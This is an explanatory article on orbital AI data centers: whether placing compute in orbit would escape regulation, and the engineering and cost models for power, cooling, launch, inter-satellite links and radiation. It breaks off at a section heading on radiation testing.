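# Orbital data centers and whether AI computing in space would escape regulation

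## What an orbital data center is and what it might escape

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose computers do the work of a data center on Earth, such as running AI models. The satellites get electricity from solar panels and exchange data with the ground by laser and radio. Nearly all of the planned ones would fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the surface. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies, five of them American, kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation. One of the five, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, received a US licence for up to one million satellites on 25 November 2026.

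Companies argue for orbital data centers mostly on the basis of power. Solar panels in the right orbit are in sunlight almost all the time, while new data centers on the ground have to wait for grid connections, land and permits. People who work on AI governance are interested because governments often regulate a computer through the country it is in, and a satellite in orbit isn't in any country. Whether that would let anyone escape regulation depends partly on what the satellite still needs from the ground.

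### One satellite and one request

One example is AI1, the first satellite model in SpaceX's planned Starmind system. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists an unfolded span of 70 metres, a height of 20 metres, and power for the chips of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models, is commonly measured in kilowatts or number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* compares the satellite with a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a cabinet that draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground. Matching a one-gigawatt data center would take more than 8,000 AI1 satellites.

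Most of the span is solar array. Quartz (2026) gives the array's output as 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square metre, which works out to 600 square metres of panel. The chips sit in a module that SpaceX says it can fill with any vendor's hardware. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. Pumps therefore push liquid from the chips through flat radiators, which give off the heat as infrared light. AI1 has up to 110 square metres of these radiators.

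Lasers would link the satellites to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation. Starlink would then pass the traffic to "authorized earth stations on the ground", according to *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio use by satellites. Earth stations, usually called ground stations, exchange data and commands with satellites by radio or laser. The computing satellites would also carry a backup radio for commands and status reports. They would carry no people, and nobody plans to visit them.

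Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, trace a user's request through a system of this general kind. Theirs is a proposed architecture and nobody has built it, but the steps are easy to follow:

1. A user types a question, and the communications satellite overhead picks it up.
2. Control software chooses a computer with room for the job, either on a nearby satellite or in a larger orbital cluster, and reserves a path to it.
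3. The chips process the whole question, then generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
4. Each token travels back through the communications satellites as soon as it exists. When one satellite moves out of the user's view, another takes over without restarting the answer.

The distance adds little delay for the user. For a satellite directly overhead at 700 to 1,200 km, Wang and colleagues calculate a round trip of 4.7 to 8 milliseconds, compared with about 240 milliseconds for the higher geostationary orbit that television satellites use. Relays between satellites add to the delay. For regulation, it matters more that the request begins and ends with a customer on Earth, who is in some country and usually has an account with a company.

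### The orbit that follows the sunset

An ordinary satellite in low orbit spends part of every lap in Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit nearly avoids this. Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. With the right combination of altitude and tilt, the plane turns 360 degrees in a year, keeping pace with the Sun. Such an orbit is called sun-synchronous. If it also follows the line between day and night, the satellite crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening local time, and its panels are almost always lit.

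How much more energy a solar panel produces in orbit depends on the site on Earth it is compared with. According to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research group Forethought, a panel in orbit produces three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on Earth. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google engineers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) give a figure of up to eight times, but they compare it with a panel at mid-latitude.

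Only some of the planned satellites would have this advantage. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, includes a sample layout in which about half of the million satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits. The rest fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and would pass through Earth's shadow on every lap.

### Training, inference and the two designs

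Training is building a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training demands much more of a network. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in parallel and have to combine their results at every step. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the traffic in Google's own clusters at hundreds of gigabits per second for each chip, while the laser links now on sale for satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second. Inference requests do not depend on each other, so a satellite can handle one by itself as long as the model fits on board.

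The two proposed designs deal with this differently. SpaceX, Google and Blue Origin favour a constellation of many separate satellites joined by lasers. Satellites spread evenly around an orbit are too far apart to work closely together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, neighbours in a ring at 800 km are about 4,900 km apart. If a model is too big for one satellite, every token of the answer then takes at least 16.4 milliseconds longer because of the transit time. Google proposes flying the satellites in a tight group instead. Its illustrative cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a close receiver collects far more of its light, enough to use the fast equipment already found in ground data centers. The target is about 10 terabits per second on each link, and Google has reached 0.8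 in each direction in a laboratory test.

The start-up Starcloud has proposed the other design, a station with docking ports along a central spine. Rockets would bring up computing modules of roughly 40 megawatts, each equal to more than 300 AI1 satellites. Cables could then replace the lasers. But people or robots would have to assemble the station in space, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that a large structure needs extra mass for strength and has more trouble dodging debris. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, points out that damage to one subsystem could disable the whole platform, whereas no single strike would disable a constellation.

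NSDPI and Forethought disagree about whether AI training or inference will move to orbit first. NSDPI expects training, because a job that runs for weeks can tolerate a slow connection to the ground. Forethought expects inference, because the links between satellites are too slow for training. Forethought's argument is stronger for the constellations that companies plan to launch, because the obstacle to training is the traffic among the chips, not the delay between satellite and user. This matters for governance because many proposals for controlling AI through its hardware start from large training runs.

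### Why governments look to the chips

Those proposals are called compute governance, which means governing AI development through rules and inspections for the chips and data centers it needs. The standard statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues. Software and data are easy to copy and hard to take back, but chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, measure what they can do, and keep them from a buyer. Only a handful of firms design the best chips, manufacture them, or build the machines that make them. A developer also needs so many chips that they are hard to hide, since housing and running them usually takes a very large building and electricity supply. A state could therefore see who is developing what, steer computing power towards uses it prefers, and enforce its rules by cutting off those who break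 them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same case for compute but warns that more countries could build their own chip industries, which would end control through the supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the international proposals, including an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "pause button" that would work through chip registries and caps on computation. It finds that these proposals are still concepts or in early negotiation, and that they depend on technical tools, such as reliable meters inside the chips, that nobody has at the required standard. A developer who moved to orbit today would escape some rules that are in force and many that are only proposed.

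Some of these advantages remain when chips are launched into orbit. The same few firms still make the chips on the ground, and a government can still count them or block their sale before launch. Launch affects the advantages that relied on buildings, which are a visible site, a power line and physical access for inspectors. It also adds a bottleneck. Forethought judges that Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, is the only near-term route to cheap orbital computing on a large scale, and SpaceX now owns an AI developer too.

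### Three claims of escape

People who say orbit would put AI "beyond regulation" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean escape from compute governance. Forethought cautiously suggests that data centers on Earth are subject to national and regional rules, "whereas AI developers could potentially exploit jurisdictional ambiguities around compute in space." The worry is that nobody could inspect an orbital training cluster or switch it off if a law or treaty required it.

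They may mean escape from export controls, the laws that require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries or buyers. The United States applies such controls to advanced AI chips. A chip in orbit has left the country without arriving in another, so it is unclear whether anyone has exported it. A customer in a restricted country might then use the chip over a network without possessing it, as cloud customers do. Such remote access to chips on the ground in a third country raises much the same problem, so the loophole is only partly due to orbit.

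Or they may mean escape from limits on power and building permits. This is the most concrete of the three meanings and the one the companies advertise. Forethought reports queues of up to five years for a grid connection in many US regions, and cites a tracker's estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed over $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. Every ground site needs its own approvals at several levels of government, while a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then keep launching on the same permission. SpaceX has also told the FCC that the main US law on environmental review does not apply to operations solely in space, though the same filing accepts that other agencies review the launches under that law.

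All three claims assume that many of these satellites will be built, which is disputed. Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called orbital data centers "ridiculous". Forethought expects no meaningful share of the world's compute to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks a large share could be there in the decade after. The outcome depends almost entirely on launch cost, the price of bringing one kilogram to low Earth orbit, which Forethought estimates has to fall about fifteenfold.

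### What a rule attaches to

Whether launching a data center frees anyone from a rule depends on what the rule applies to. There are four main possibilities, and moving the hardware to orbit changes only the first directly.

| The rule attaches to | Example | After the computer goes to orbit |
|---|---|---|
| A place | A building permit or a grid connection | It no longer covers the running computer. It still covers the chip factory, the launch site and the ground stations. |
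| A chip | A licence to export a listed processor | The maker and the buyer are still on the ground, and so is the chip until launch. |
| A company or person | A duty on a developer to report accidents | It applies as before, for as long as the developer stays within the country's reach. |
| A market | Conditions on AI services for users in the European Union | They apply as before, for as long as the provider wants those users. |

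A launch can still weaken the other kinds of rule indirectly, by making violations harder to detect or stop. A firm that moves its computers to orbit could also move its headquarters to a more lenient country, but it could do that without launching anything.

Engineers who plan space missions already treat legal compliance as a requirement. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) gives a formula for choosing whether to run a task on the spacecraft itself, in an orbital data center, at a ground station or in an ordinary data center. The formula scores each location on speed, cost and reliability. It also applies a yes-or-no legal test, which covers rules such as those on arms exports and data protection. A location that fails this test scores minus infinity, which rules it out regardless of its other advantages.

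The boldest claim of escape is that orbit is a legal vacuum. *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma, calls orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships", out of reach of audits and subpoenas. Sharma argues that courts on Earth cannot seize these servers and regulators cannot board them. But Sharma also accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over a SpaceX satellite, and that European and Indian privacy laws still cover the data of people in those places. The complaint is therefore about enforcement, which is narrower than the title suggests. Even enforcement remains partly possible, because a court can fine the company that owns a satellite it cannot seize.

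National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) makes a different argument, that identifiable jurisdiction "largely" breaks down for a machine that crosses every jurisdiction on Earth every 90 to 120 minutes. But the law in force on a satellite does not change with the country below. Under the space treaties, the state that has registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it flies, as the Lisbon space lawyers Lupi and de Sá e Frade explain in *In orbit* (2026). They write that orbital data centers operate in a physical vacuum "but not in a regulatory vacuum". If anything, they expect too many laws to apply at once, with several states claiming authority over one constellation. They do see gaps in the law. The liability treaty, for instance, was written to cover physical damage, such as a satellite falling on a house, and does not address purely economic losses,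 such as those from a data breach.

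## Calculations of power, heat and cost

The energy claim is the easiest of the three claims of escape to check, because much of it is arithmetic. Sunlight is plentiful in orbit, and radiators of a practical size can get rid of the heat. It is harder to say whether computing there would be cheaper than on Earth. That depends on a satellite's mass per kilowatt supplied, its construction and launch costs, and how long its chips last. Published models differ on all of this, mostly because they use different values for a few inputs.

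### How much the sunlight is worth

Manufacturers rate solar panels by their output under light of 1,000 watts per square metre. At a good site on Earth, night and weather reduce a panel's average output over the year to 28 to 32% of its rating, the range Forethought uses for its ground comparison. Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and a panel in dawn-dusk orbit can collect it about 95% of the time. Its average output is therefore 129% of its rating, or 4 to 4.6 times as much as on the ground. Other sites and panels widen the range to three to five times.

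Wear reduces this advantage. SpaceX uses cheap silicon cells on its Starlink satellites, and Forethought assumes that such cells lose 8% of their output to radiation each year. After five years they produce 66% of their original power, so a satellite that needs full power for all five years has to start with an array about 1.5 times as large. Radiation-hardened cells barely degrade, but they cost at least a hundred times as much per watt.

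The range of three to five also applies only to the dawn-dusk orbit. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives formulas for other orbits. At 550 km and a moderate tilt, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow. During the other hour, its panels have to both run the chips and charge the batteries. With Turyshev's values, the array has to be more than 50% larger than in the dawn-dusk orbit, and the batteries add four to eight kilograms per kilowatt. About half of the satellites in SpaceX's sample constellation would need larger arrays and more battery mass for this reason.

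For each kilowatt of continuous power over five years, the Starlink-like solar array that Forethought models weighs 17.6 kg and costs $1,198 to make, before launch. On Earth, a kilowatt from an off-grid plant with solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine costs $5,590 over the same period. Dividing the $4,392 difference by 17.6 kg gives a break-even launch cost of about $250 per kilogram. If the ground plant can't use gas, it needs enough batteries for several days of bad weather, and the break-even launch cost rises to about $1,090 per kilogram.

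Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead divide the cost of launching an existing satellite by its power and its lifetime. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, this comes to $810 per kilowatt per year for a Starlink v2 mini and $7,500 for a OneWeb satellite. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. The satellite figures are minimums because they exclude the cost of building the satellite.

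Cheap electricity would save a data center relatively little, because chips and servers cost far more than power. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026), a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, estimates that a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on energy. Forethought estimates that the chips and servers cost $25.6 billion and last around five years, which is about $5.1 billion a year. Free power would therefore save the equivalent of about an eighth of the yearly hardware cost.

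The better argument for orbit is speed. Turyshev calculates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projections that American data centers will add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average load each year up to 2028, and the grid must deliver this power where and when developers need it. But developers can already avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. xAI, Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines in Memphis and had its data center running in 122 days. Forethought concludes that none of the limits on the ground is binding yet. Orbital data centers therefore have to compete with on-site gas and solar power, which is available now and which Forethought expects to cost about as much as a grid connection.

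### Getting rid of the heat

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a satellite's radiators lose heat:

P = εσT⁴

P is the power radiated by each square metre of surface, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. Because P is proportional to the fourth power of T, a modest rise in temperature lets a much smaller radiator emit the same heat.

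Forethought's example is a flat white panel at 20°C (293 K) with an emissivity of 0.92. Each face radiates 385 watts per square metre, for a total of 770. Sunlight hits one face head-on, and the white paint absorbs 9% of it, or 123 watts. Earth adds a little more through reflected sunlight and infrared radiation. Forethought calculates that the panel absorbs 137 watts per square metre in total, so it sheds a net 633.

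This figure is wrong because Forethought applies the 9% to Earth's infrared as well as to sunlight. White paint reflects visible light but radiates infrared well, and a surface absorbs any given wavelength as well as it emits it. The right factor for Earth's infrared is therefore the emissivity, 0.92, as in Turyshev's version of the equation. This correction raises the infrared absorbed from 5 watts to 53 and lowers the net figure to about 585. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of heat to lose therefore needs 171 square metres of panel instead of 158.

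The correction changes little. Radiators make up 4.5% of total cost in Forethought's most cautious scenario, so making them 8% larger adds less than half a percent to the total. Keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun would also more than recover the loss, raising the net figure to about 708 watts.

Temperature matters much more. At 40°C the same panel loses about 818 watts per square metre, so 122 square metres are enough. SpaceX's AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiator for chips that average 120 kilowatts. If that figure is the area of the panels and both faces radiate, the corrected formula gives a panel temperature of about 60°C at the average load and 76°C at the 150-kilowatt peak. The panels would be seven or eight degrees cooler if they were edge-on to the Sun.

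Heat flows from the chips to the radiators only if the chips are hotter. Forethought puts the practical limit for coolant temperature at 40 to 60°C, since today's chips slow themselves down at about 85°C. AI1 would run near or above that limit. Running hot also wastes power. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026), a concept study from the University of Austin, estimates that a chip with coolant at 60°C uses about a third more energy per token than one with coolant at 35°C.

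Other models give very different radiator areas for the same 100 kilowatts of chips, mostly because they assume different temperatures and because some count one face of the radiator while others count both.

| Model | Radiator temperature | Faces counted | Other assumptions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Berkel | 97°C | Two | A perfect radiator that absorbs nothing | 47 m² |
| Forethought, corrected | 20°C | Two | Sunlight on one face | 171 m² |
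| Turyshev | 77°C | One | 25% more heat from pumps, radios and other equipment | 250 m² |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 35°C | One | The radiator is the back of the solar panel | 290 m² |

Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) at the Boston Consulting Group use the largest figure, roughly 400 square metres, in *Space-Based Data Centers*. That works out to 250 watts per square metre, about what one side of a radiator near room temperature can lose. They expect lighter radiators to cut the area by up to 30% and better coolant loops to cut the remainder by another 40%, which would leave as little as 168 square metres.

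The radiators' weight is less certain than their required size. Those on the International Space Station radiate 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects 175 from carbon-fibre panels at 20°C and 360 from thinner panels at 40°C, or about 160 and 340 after the infrared correction. NASA has tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown a radiator this light at close to the necessary size. Turyshev allows 5 kg per square metre, against Forethought's 2.4 to 3.6, partly because a speck of debris can puncture a coolant loop. The expected number of punctures grows with area and time, so a large radiator needs separate sections with valves between them. Heavy radiators would matter mainly if launch stays expensive. Forethought calculates that if no design improves on the space station's, the extra cost would be over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, but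 $1.7 billion at $50 per kilogram.

### Forethought's cost model

Forethought compares six ways to run one gigawatt of computing for five years. The last column below excludes the $25.6 billion for chips and servers, which Forethought assumes cost the same everywhere.

| Scenario | Total, $ billion | Without chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, own solar and gas plant | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, grid connection | 37.6 | 12.0 |
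| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Computing in orbit costs about the same as on the ground when launch costs around $100 per kilogram. Even in the best case, orbit saves less than a fifth of the cost of the cheapest ground scenario, because chips make up most of the cost either way. The assumed weight of the equipment also changes from row to row. It is 17% lighter than on Earth in the $100 scenario and 54% lighter in the $50 scenario. Forethought spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on the ground over 20 years, but the cost of a satellite over only five.

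All three orbital totals include the cost of chip failures. In a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips that Meta ran on the ground, hardware failed 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. A technician on the ground can replace the failed part so the job can continue. Nobody can do that in orbit, so the solar panel and radiator that served a failed chip also go unused. Forethought assumes a yearly loss of 9%, based on Meta's experience. At that rate, 62% of the chips still work after five years (0.91⁵) and 38% of the capacity is lost. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, which it excludes because an operator on Earth would have to buy the same replacements.

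This charge is arguably too high for the failure rate assumed. The 38% is the share of chips lost by the end of the fifth year, and fewer are dead for most of that period. Turyshev's formula, which averages over the satellite's life, gives a penalty of about 25% with the same 9% annual failure rate. But Turyshev also points out that chips in orbit fall behind newer ones on the ground. If performance per watt improves by 20% a year and 10% of the satellites fail each year, the penalty is 93%. Operators on the ground have old chips too, but they can replace them without throwing away the power supply.

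### What a launch might cost

A launch cost of $100 per kilogram is a fifteenth of today's roughly $1,500. Forethought calculates launch cost from the number of times SpaceX can fly each Starship, which it assumes costs $90 million to build. If both stages fly ten times, the build cost is $9 million per flight, and operations and refurbishment add $5 million. With 150 tonnes on board, that comes to $93 per kilogram. The cost falls to $51 at 25 flights and $19 at 100. If SpaceX can reuse only the booster, the cost stays at about $228, and orbital computing remains more expensive than any of the ground scenarios.

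Ten flights is a modest assumption for the lower stage, since SpaceX's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times and the record is 33. Reuse of the upper stage is unproven. It has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C without expensive repairs, and in early 2026 SpaceX had not yet caught one or flown one twice.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead project launch prices from the past trend. Since SpaceX's first rocket, the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched has doubled. Starting from the Falcon Heavy's $1,800, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tonnes, or about 1,800 Starship flights. At 180 flights a year, that would take until about 2035. If SpaceX launches only 104,000 tonnes by then, the price would be around $300. The projection assumes that the trend will continue through a change of rocket, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues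 acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

They also separate what a launch costs SpaceX from what SpaceX charges. They put the cost at $60 per kilogram or less if each rocket flies ten times, but a customer would pay nearly $250 per kilogram at the highest estimates of SpaceX's current margins. Orbit could therefore be competitive for SpaceX's own satellites but too expensive for a rival that has to buy launches from SpaceX.

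### Where the other models differ

The biggest disagreement is over how much computing power a tonne of satellite supplies.

| Source | Kilowatts per tonne | Tonnes to launch for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues | 112 | 8,900 |
| Musk | 100 | 10,000 |
| Elbert and colleagues, implied by their launch bill | 50 | 20,000 |
| Forethought, implied by its slow scenario | 24 | 41,000 |
| Turyshev | 17 to 29 | 34,000 to 59,000 |

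Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 10 kg of satellite per kilowatt and calculates that launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion. At 40 kg per kilowatt, which is in the lower half of Turyshev's range, the launch would cost $8 billion at the same price per kilogram.

Turyshev calculates the weight part by part. For each kilowatt that reaches the chips, the solar array weighs 16.9 kg and the radiator 12.5 kg. The frame, engines, shielding, communications and packaging for the chips add 5 to 30 kg. Turyshev assumes that the solar arrays supply 100 watts per kilogram, which is within the range of current spacecraft.

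Gaalema and colleagues describe a satellite that would reach Musk's number. It is a single sheet about 20 metres wide and 2.2 km long, made of some 16,000 panels that each power one kilowatt of chips. Each panel has a film of solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and the chips in between. The radiator also holds the panel together, so the solar cells need no separate frame. The satellite would weigh about 150 tonnes and launch rolled up in one Starship.

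The design assumes custom versions of every component, including solar cells that layer perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material, on silicon thinner than a human hair. It also assumes a 3 mm plastic shield against protons and an altitude of 1,000 km, where Forethought expects chips to degrade within one or two years even with shielding. Reaching 100 kilowatts per tonne is physically possible, but no satellite like this exists.

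The cost of building the satellites gets less attention than the cost of launch but may matter as much. Turyshev adds the two together. Power, cooling and buildings on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can match them only if launch and construction together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Ground links, operations and early failures reduce that allowance. In Forethought's scenario with launch at $100 per kilogram, everything except chips costs $9.4 billion for 40,000 tonnes, or $235 per kilogram. That leaves $135 per kilogram to build and test the satellites and supply spares. The two models are therefore closer than their conclusions, which differ because Forethought expects satellites to become very cheap to make.

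Solar arrays are a good test of that expectation. Forethought prices them at $0.75 per watt because Starlink's cells resemble those sold for use on Earth. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Starlink-type array costs $10 to $30 per watt today and will cost $5 to $20 in future, though they call these estimates very rough. Supplying one kilowatt continuously takes about 1,600 watts of new panels. At $5 per watt, Forethought's $100 scenario would cost nearly $7 billion more per gigawatt, not counting spares, and orbit would be more expensive than a grid connection.

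Consultants' estimates are less favorable to orbit than Forethought's. Elbert and colleagues model ownership over 20 years and find that a data center in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth today. Part of the difference is the price of launch, which at $1,500 per kilogram adds $30 billion per gigawatt each time the satellites need replacing. If launch becomes two-thirds cheaper and satellites half as heavy, orbit still costs 1.8 times as much with a failure rate of 30% and 1.5 times as much with a rate of 10%. In their most favorable case, with Starship fully developed and a failure rate of 5%, orbit costs 1.1 times as much.

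Part of the remaining gap with Forethought comes from different assumptions about failures. Forethought assumes that satellites lose chips one by one, while Elbert and colleagues allow for failures that disable a whole satellite. Estimates of how much more computing costs in orbit than on the ground today also vary. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers* puts the premium at only about 50%, while *To Boldly Go*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says orbit costs several times more with current technology.

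### A million tonnes a year

Van Berkel quotes Musk's plan to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year at 100 kilowatts per tonne, which would add 100 gigawatts a year. This would take about 6,700 Starship flights a year if each carried 150 tonnes, or 5,000 if each carried 200 tonnes, which works out to 14 to 18 flights a day.

In Forethought's slow scenario, 18 Starships each fly every six days in 2031, making 1,095 flights and putting about 4 gigawatts into orbit. At 150 tonnes per flight, that is 24 kilowatts per tonne, a quarter of Musk's figure. At that ratio, launching 100 gigawatts a year would take 20,000 to 27,000 flights. The 145 Starship flights a year that US regulators had approved by May 2026 would lift about half a gigawatt. In the fast scenario, at least 48 Starships make more than 10,000 flights a year from 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts is in orbit by the end of 2030,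 which is the amount Musk wants to add every year.

The need to replace old satellites makes the target even harder to reach. If satellites last five years, launching 100 gigawatts a year builds up to 500 gigawatts, after which every launch only replaces worn-out satellites. The one million satellites that SpaceX may launch would supply 120 gigawatts if all of them were AI1s.

The slow scenario's 4 gigawatts is near the bottom of Turyshev's range for one year's growth in American demand. At that scale, orbital data centers could noticeably relieve the grid, but most new data centers would still be on the ground.

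### Why slow links favour inference

A gigawatt in orbit cannot do everything a gigawatt on Earth can. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each, both training an AI model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Each rack or satellite holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. After each step, all the copies have to average their corrections to the parameters before any can continue.

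The averaging sends data across the entire network. Van Berkel measures the network's capacity by dividing it into two halves and adding up the capacity of the links between them. The total is 28,800 terabytes per second for the racks. It is 10 terabytes per second for satellites in a cube of 20 by 20 by 20, each with 100-gigabit laser links to six neighbours, and 2.25 terabytes per second for satellites in a flat sheet.

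Van Berkel estimates that training performs about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the cluster, based on typical values of six calculations per parameter for each token, 12 bytes of data per parameter and a million tokens in each step. At ten terabytes per second, the cube could therefore perform 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, 400 times fewer than the ground cluster's 2 × 10²¹. The sheet would be about 1,800 times slower than the ground cluster. Van Berkel calls the model crude and concludes only that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground.

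That conclusion depends on the speed of the lasers and the number of tokens per step. Google's target of 10 terabits per second is 100 times faster than the links in this calculation, and on bandwidth alone it would bring the cube to a quarter of the ground cluster's speed. A job that handles ten times as many tokens between averages sends a tenth of the traffic for the same work. Delay would still slow the satellites, because a message may have to pass through many of them. Thousands of satellites would also have to fly a few hundred metres apart and keep up to 48,000 laser beams on target. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

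More powerful satellites alone would not solve the problem. If each carried eight times as much computing, the cube would shrink to 10 by 10 by 10 satellites, and only a quarter as many links would cross the middle. Wires would help more, but only within one satellite. Gaalema and colleagues connect their panels with copper but still restrict the design to inference, because they consider the delay between panels too long for training.

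Inference avoids most of this, since one satellite can answer a request without consulting the others. It also sends little data over the link to the ground. Turyshev estimates that a laser that peaks at 200 gigabits per second averages only about 26, because ground stations are often out of view or under cloud. That would let a 100-kilowatt satellite exchange 148 gigabytes with Earth for each kilowatt-hour its chips use. Gaalema and colleagues put the energy for one token at about 0.2 joules, so a kilowatt-hour produces some 18 million tokens. At around four bytes each, those tokens come to roughly 70 megabytes of text, about one two-thousandth of what the link can carry. Video, or work on large files stored on Earth, would use far more of the link.

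Turyshev nonetheless lists long training runs among the jobs that suit orbit, if operators load the data in advance. But the model's data limit covers only traffic between orbit and ground, not the traffic among satellites that van Berkel measures.

### Chips may run out first

Orbital data centers can use plentiful sunlight only if they have enough chips. At Forethought's price, the chips and servers for 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Forethought expects chip production to limit orbital data centers before launches do, once Starship works as planned. Gaalema and colleagues likewise think that, even with unprecedented investment, chip factories may be unable to keep up with demand, and that processors and memory would then sell for far more than they cost to make.

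If chips are the scarce input, each chip sent into orbit is one fewer for data centers on Earth. Orbital data centers would then move some of the world's AI computing without adding much to the total, and a government that controls the chip supply would still have control over computing in both places.

### When orbit might compete

The forecasts depend on these assumptions. Musk's forecast of two or three years requires light satellites and a reusable Starship almost immediately. Forethought says orbital and ground costs could be equal in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, and considers it credible that orbit could take even most new computing capacity during the 2030s. Bain & Company expects growth to begin in the early 2030s. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a date only for reaching the launch price, which they put in the mid-2030s.

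Elbert and colleagues expect orbital data centers to still cost about 50% more than those on the ground in ten years. But they also expect them to take 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, because some customers would pay extra, for example to process government data without sending it through foreign networks. NSDPI also doubts that orbital costs will soon match those on the ground, but thinks the strategic value may justify the expense. If they are right, some orbital data centers will exist even if the energy argument fails.

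Modeling alone cannot settle which of these forecasts is right, because the numbers that would decide it describe hardware that has not flown. The yearly loss of 9% comes from chips in a building on Earth. Orbit has no dust or humidity, which might lower the rate, but radiation and repeated heating and cooling might raise it. Turyshev models a radiator as having a single average temperature, but a real one has hot and cold spots, passes through moving shadows, and has to unfold after launch without leaking. Engineers can test some of this on the ground, but only years of operation will show how often large satellites full of AI chips fail.

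SpaceX is more cautious with investors than Musk is in public. The company warned in a May 2026 filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted by van Berkel, that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

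## Tests of chips and computers flown in orbit

Most of the values in the cost models come from equipment on the ground, so even small hardware tests in orbit matter. These tests show that an ordinary AI chip can survive the radiation in low orbit and do useful work there, but they are too small and too short to show how often such chips would fail in a large fleet. The cost case also depends on a rocket whose upper stage did not return to the launch tower until November 2026.

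### What radiation does to a chip

Fast protons and other particles constantly pass through satellites in low orbit, and they harm chips in two ways. They leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, and over the years this charge can build up until the chip fails. Engineers measure the total radiation dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram. A single particle can also instantly turn a stored 0 into a 1 or corrupt a calculation without damaging the chip.

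These bit flips are common. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) uses a standard model's estimate of one flip per 100,000 bits per day for an older type of memory at 550 km, or about 42 a day in half a megabyte. Error-correcting codes can repair most single flips in memory, but they don't protect the calculations.

Satellite builders can buy chips hardened against radiation, and Starlink satellites use some for control and communications. But hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind, so van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. An orbital data center would have to use ordinary AI chips and protect them with shielding and software.

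### Google's proton-beam test

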